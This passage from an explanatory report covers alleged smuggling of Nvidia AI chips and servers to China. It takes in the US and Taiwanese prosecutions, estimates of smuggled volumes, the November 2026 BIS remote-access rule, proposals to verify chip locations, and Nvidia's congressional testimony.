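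The Commerce Department then planned an end-use check, an inspection by US officials to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas, then packing the replicas in Super Micro boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

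Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The original indictment did not include the obstruction charge.

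EconoTimes dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who still denies the charges. But as a witness who handled the dummy servers and dealt with Liaw, Sun could be valuable to prosecutors, although Liaw's lawyers would no doubt point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence.

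Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, the judge delayed it after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Patel gives the new date as March 2027, while the more recent EconoTimes report says Liaw is due in court on 3 May.

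### Four more American cases

The remaining cases are at an early stage, as far as is publicly known, and the table describes allegations.

| Defendants and place | Hardware | Value | Route | Latest stage known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang; El Monte, California | Nvidia GPUs | Tens of millions of dollars | Often Singapore or Malaysia | Arrests, August 2025 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and two others; Tampa, Florida (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges, November 2025 |
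| Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy English; Georgia | 750 servers ordered, then another 500 | About $170 million for the first order | Thailand | Criminal complaints, March 2026 |
| Greg Lui; Los Angeles area, California | Servers containing American GPUs | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment, September 2026; arrest, 1 October |

These values measure different things, so adding them together does not give a meaningful total. Dennis's total of about $974 million for the Houston, New York, Florida and Lui cases combines hardware that allegedly reached China, attempted exports and payments received. The Georgia orders would add at least $170 million, but the defendants never received those servers.

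Geng and Yang allegedly ran ALX Solutions from a strip-mall office. The company appeared within weeks of the first chip rule in 2022 and made 21 shipments over the next twenty months, declaring them as ordinary video cards that needed no license, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*. In a separate case against four defendants, prosecutors said the Florida company Janford Realtor had never completed a real-estate deal. One defendant is the chief executive of an Alabama AI company, and the charges also cover HP supercomputers containing Nvidia chips, according to Peters, in *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*.

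The Georgia complaints describe a failed purchase. In October 2023 English, claiming to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company, including 600 with a chip that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order, according to the Justice Department.

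That month, in an email thread about a compliance review, English asked the supplier to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale did not go through. English then tried to order 500 servers for a second Thai company, also without success.

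The defendants' messages may be harder to explain away than the orders. When Kelly passed on a request for details of English's company, its customers and its revenue, English allegedly answered, "I fake these weeks ago." Prosecutors cite as evidence an exchange in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly to take China out of a draft message to possible partners because it would attract the government's attention. Kelly replied that he had already told other people similar things, and Zheng reassured him that "no one can hold it as evidence".

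Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. He is accused of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. He and others allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and gave false documents about who would receive them. In one transaction he ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), quotes an FBI official saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, and a prosecutor saying only that he had smuggled it to China.

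In its account of five prosecutions, EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one chip case, but it does not name the case, the court or the evidence. No other report of the ruling is known. Hoyt's order in Houston does not fit the description well, because it concerned what prosecutors had to disclose rather than what a jury could hear. EconoTimes also mentions judgments without saying which defendants received them, so some entries in the table may be out of date.

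### Taiwan's indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 Super Micro servers containing B300s, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip. One of the nine is reportedly a manager at Nvidia. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. The case is separate from the one in New York, although both concern Super Micro equipment and alleged deception of the company's compliance system.

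Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to resell them to customers in places such as China. Orders for eight or more also triggered an on-site inspection. A Taiwanese trading company, Flying Tiger Tech, allegedly obtained approval and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a recognized Super Micro distributor, placed the order for it, which helped Flying Tiger avoid closer scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Taiwan was thus the false destination, as Thailand and Malaysia allegedly were in the American cases.

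### How the schemes worked and where they failed

Like the Russian network that used Bogonikolos, each scheme allegedly started with a front buyer, either a shell company such as Hao Global or a working business such as EarthMade. The buyer, or someone acting for it, then named a false end user. In most cases the goods next went to a third country, where a freight company or pass-through buyer sent them on to China. Relabeling could happen before export, as in New Jersey, or after the goods reached Asia, as allegedly happened with the unmarked boxes in the Super Micro case.

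Shipping through a third country made the first export look legal, because the license requirement did not yet cover Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. (BIS announced a change in November 2026.) A customs officer checking Lui's shipments against their paperwork would have seen an allowed product going to an allowed destination, since the lie was about what would happen to the servers after they arrived.

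The Georgia scheme failed at the second step, when the supplier and the chipmaker questioned the supposed end user, and none of the servers left the country. In Florida, agents stopped the 50 H200s on their way out, but the defendants had allegedly already exported 400 A100s. The New Jersey part of Gatekeeper failed during relabeling, when the chips had been bought but many were still in an American warehouse.

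It is less clear how investigators first learned of the other schemes. The 21 shipments in the ALX case suggest that investigators worked at least partly from export records. In Lui's case, the payments were an obvious warning sign because shipping companies do not usually pay for their customers' servers. Those payments ended in October 2024, two years before his arrest.

The documented checks in the Super Micro case took place only after the servers were supposed to have reached the buyer's warehouses. Super Micro conducted its audit about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China, and the Commerce Department carried out its inspection four months later. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas if the stickers matched, but switching on a few of the machines probably would have.

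## How much smuggling is caught and what the government has changed

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. Public estimates run from tens of thousands to more than a million, and prosecutors have proved only a tiny part of that in court.

### Two estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers ran a simulation many times, drawing new values each time for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy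 in bulk from server makers and send part of each purchase to China.

The CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock claims implied around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

The newest full estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than one and an A100 as less. Counted as chips, Epoch's median for 2024 is 169,000, not far from CNAS's figure.

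Epoch made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. For the export end, it listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, discounted them for errors, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of gray-market sellers by the likely volume each one handled. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods use some of the same news reports, and the second relies heavily on CNAS.

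Customs records provide a rougher check on the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might ordinary differences in how two countries record goods that pass through a port. The figures therefore support the larger estimates without proving them.

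### The share that appears in criminal cases

Epoch's list lets readers compare its estimate with the American prosecutions for the same period. The broad count below treats all $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case as diverted, while the narrow count includes only the $510 million worth that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of 2025.

| Case | Broad count (H100-equivalents) | Narrow count (H100-equivalents) |
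|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 28,800 |
| Lui (EarthMade) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | 126 |
| Total | about 156,500 | about 44,300 |
| Share of 660,000 | 24% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that the allegations are true, that the chips arrived, and that the $510 million worth of servers held the same mix of chips as the rest. Prosecutors charged Lui after Epoch published, so his figure is $300 million divided by $25,000, the price per H100 in another case on Epoch's list. The table omits Gong and Yuan because the number of chips in their cases is unknown. For Hsu's company, Epoch counts only the 1,776 chips that his plea deal indicates reached China, not the 7,000 mentioned in court filings.

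Across Epoch's range, the broad count would be 10% to 54% of smuggled computing power, and the narrow count 3% to 15%. These shares are not an independent test of Epoch's estimate, because Epoch built its total partly from the same cases by assuming a detection rate of about a quarter. A result of 24% is therefore close to that assumption. However, the shares are similar against the gray-market estimate alone, at 22% for the broad count and 6% for the narrow one.

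Even the higher share is weak evidence of how much smuggling the government prevents, because most of these chips had allegedly left before anyone was charged. Hsu's case is the only one in the table with both a guilty plea and a specific number of chips. Those 1,776 chips are about 0.3% of Epoch's median estimate.

One of the largest items on Epoch's list comes from press reports rather than a prosecution. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia missed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's opaque ownership may include ties to China. It also concluded that its count of diverted chips, based on six months of government records,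 was almost certainly too low.

### DeepSeek

US officials have alleged more about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek than they have publicly shown. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In April 2025, the House select committee on China said DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted chips. In June 2025, a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use Southeast Asian shell companies to get more. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

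In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If true, that would be stronger evidence of a violation, because the United States had never allowed sales of those chips to China. The official did not explain how the government got this information. DeepSeek is not known to have been criminally charged in the United States over its chips.

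### The agency's resources

BIS has had a small staff to enforce export controls, with fewer than 200 enforcement agents and about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years. In 2023, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia. BIS has typically carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, across all kinds of controlled products.

Figures for the enforcement budget differ. Peters gave $87 million for fiscal 2025. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, put federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. CNAS used $55 million, from an earlier budget document. The three figures probably count different activities, but all are smaller than the value of the hardware in Hsu's case alone.

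The Bureau of Industry and Security had a total budget of $191 million in June 2025. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, a 64% increase, and Congress provided about $235 million. CNAS argued that extra money would pay for itself, since several of the smuggling operations reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That seems optimistic for shell companies like Hao Global but plausible for large companies.

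Members of Congress have also criticized how the Commerce Department used its existing powers. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

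### The rule of 19 November 2026

The main change so far is a rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it could take effect before the public commented. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and a company already in one of those countries needs one to pass the chips on. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. No license is needed if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but a company supplying its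 Malaysian competitor needs one.

The rule is a real obstacle to the route that Lui and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used, because the false customer would now have to get past a government licensing officer as well as the seller's compliance staff. But Taiwan, the declared destination in the Keelung case, is not on the list. The rule also does not stop a front company from buying chips inside the United States, as Gong's associates allegedly did. Smugglers may also try to use the exception by setting up buyers with an American parent company.

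The second part of the rule deals with chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data center in another country, and until November American rules generally allowed this. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models there and take the models home.

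Under the new control, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Overseas subsidiaries of those companies count too. Under export law, being aware that something is highly likely counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs.

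Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total computing score of 12 million, on the scale BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, as do about 2,400 A100s. Chips at several sites count together if the operator runs those sites as one linked system. A data center that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold also needs a license. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show a user.

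Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The law firm says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested, so disputes over past rentals are likely.

The rule also narrows the kind of gap that Sophgo exposed, by making it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

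### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would test whether a chip is still at the destination listed on its license application. In the version that has attracted most interest, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look farther away.

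Such a system could have helped expose the warehouses allegedly filled with dummy servers, because the dummies could not have replied. It works less well near borders, where the delay may not show which side a chip is on. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network sends no reply, so investigators would learn that something might be wrong but not where the chip had gone. The delay also does not show who is using a chip, so location checks do not address remote rental.

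*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that these signals, backed by physical inspections of suspicious cases, would be the most practical form of location verification. The researchers think the cost would be manageable but not trivial, and that location verification would mainly help by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs. They also think public debate has paid too little attention to its shortcomings. They recommend that companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one.

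The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose signals from the chip or settle for periodic on-site audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the day of relabeling before the Super Micro inspection supports the objection.

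In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the act and two other chip-security bills in the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other opponents object to adding these measures to the defense bill. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the additions would harm the American chip industry.

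### Nvidia's changing account

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and the company dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". That position became hard to defend as prosecutions accumulated, and harder after the reports about Megaspeed, because Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 but was chief executive again when he testified to Congress.

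On 30 November, the day before his first appearance, Nvidia announced a compliance plan. It includes a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence, all reporting to Huang (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). A new board committee will oversee export compliance. The company also plans on-site checks after shipment and will require new cloud customers outside the United States to use security software (AiSeek, 2026, *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan*).

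Nvidia already has a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small share of the world's total. Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Members of two House committees interviewed Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours on 1 December. Meeks said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary, cited in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. The Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee called this "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness"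 over national security risks*.

Huang's statements about Megaspeed shifted within two days. He told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, the company "did not divert chips to China". In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He still maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records.

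### The argument over policy

Advocates of stricter enforcement conclude that the government cannot leave customer screening to companies that profit from the sales. Burnham wants Congress to require more scrutiny of chip purchases inside the United States, before customs officers become involved. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that the government certify chip distributors and make them use approved shipping companies. CNAS favors rewards for whistleblowers. This may be the cheapest of these ideas, since several schemes involved warehouse workers, freight companies and sales staff who could have reported them.

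China's government rejects the controls. It has long accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 and cited American proposals to track the location of chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

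The Southeast Asian governments have been more accommodating. Singapore's ministries responded to the November rule by saying they do not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' export controls, but were seeking "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case about servers worth $390 million. Malaysia promised tighter checks under American pressure in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and in July it began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips. Both countries can fairly complain that the new rule burdens their legitimate data-center companies while exempting American ones operating nearby.

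The administration's own sales policy is harder to reconcile with strict enforcement. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would deny licenses to export H200s to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Critics say this undercuts the prosecutions, and the defense in the Houston case has already tried to exploit it. Meeks also accuses the administration of failing to vet the applications carefully.

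Prosecutors answer that those exports had no license. The administration also argues that licensed sales go to approved buyers, with limits on volume and a 25% payment to the US government, and that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. BIS at least learns who has the chips when a sale is licensed.

Legal sales might also reduce smuggling. The gray market boomed when the United States blocked H20 sales between April and July 2025, with reported sales of more than $1 billion, and demand seemed to fall when the ban ended. But the H200 is no substitute for the newest chips. Epoch estimates that B200s and B300s made up about half of what smugglers took to China in 2025, and the H200 policy covers neither.
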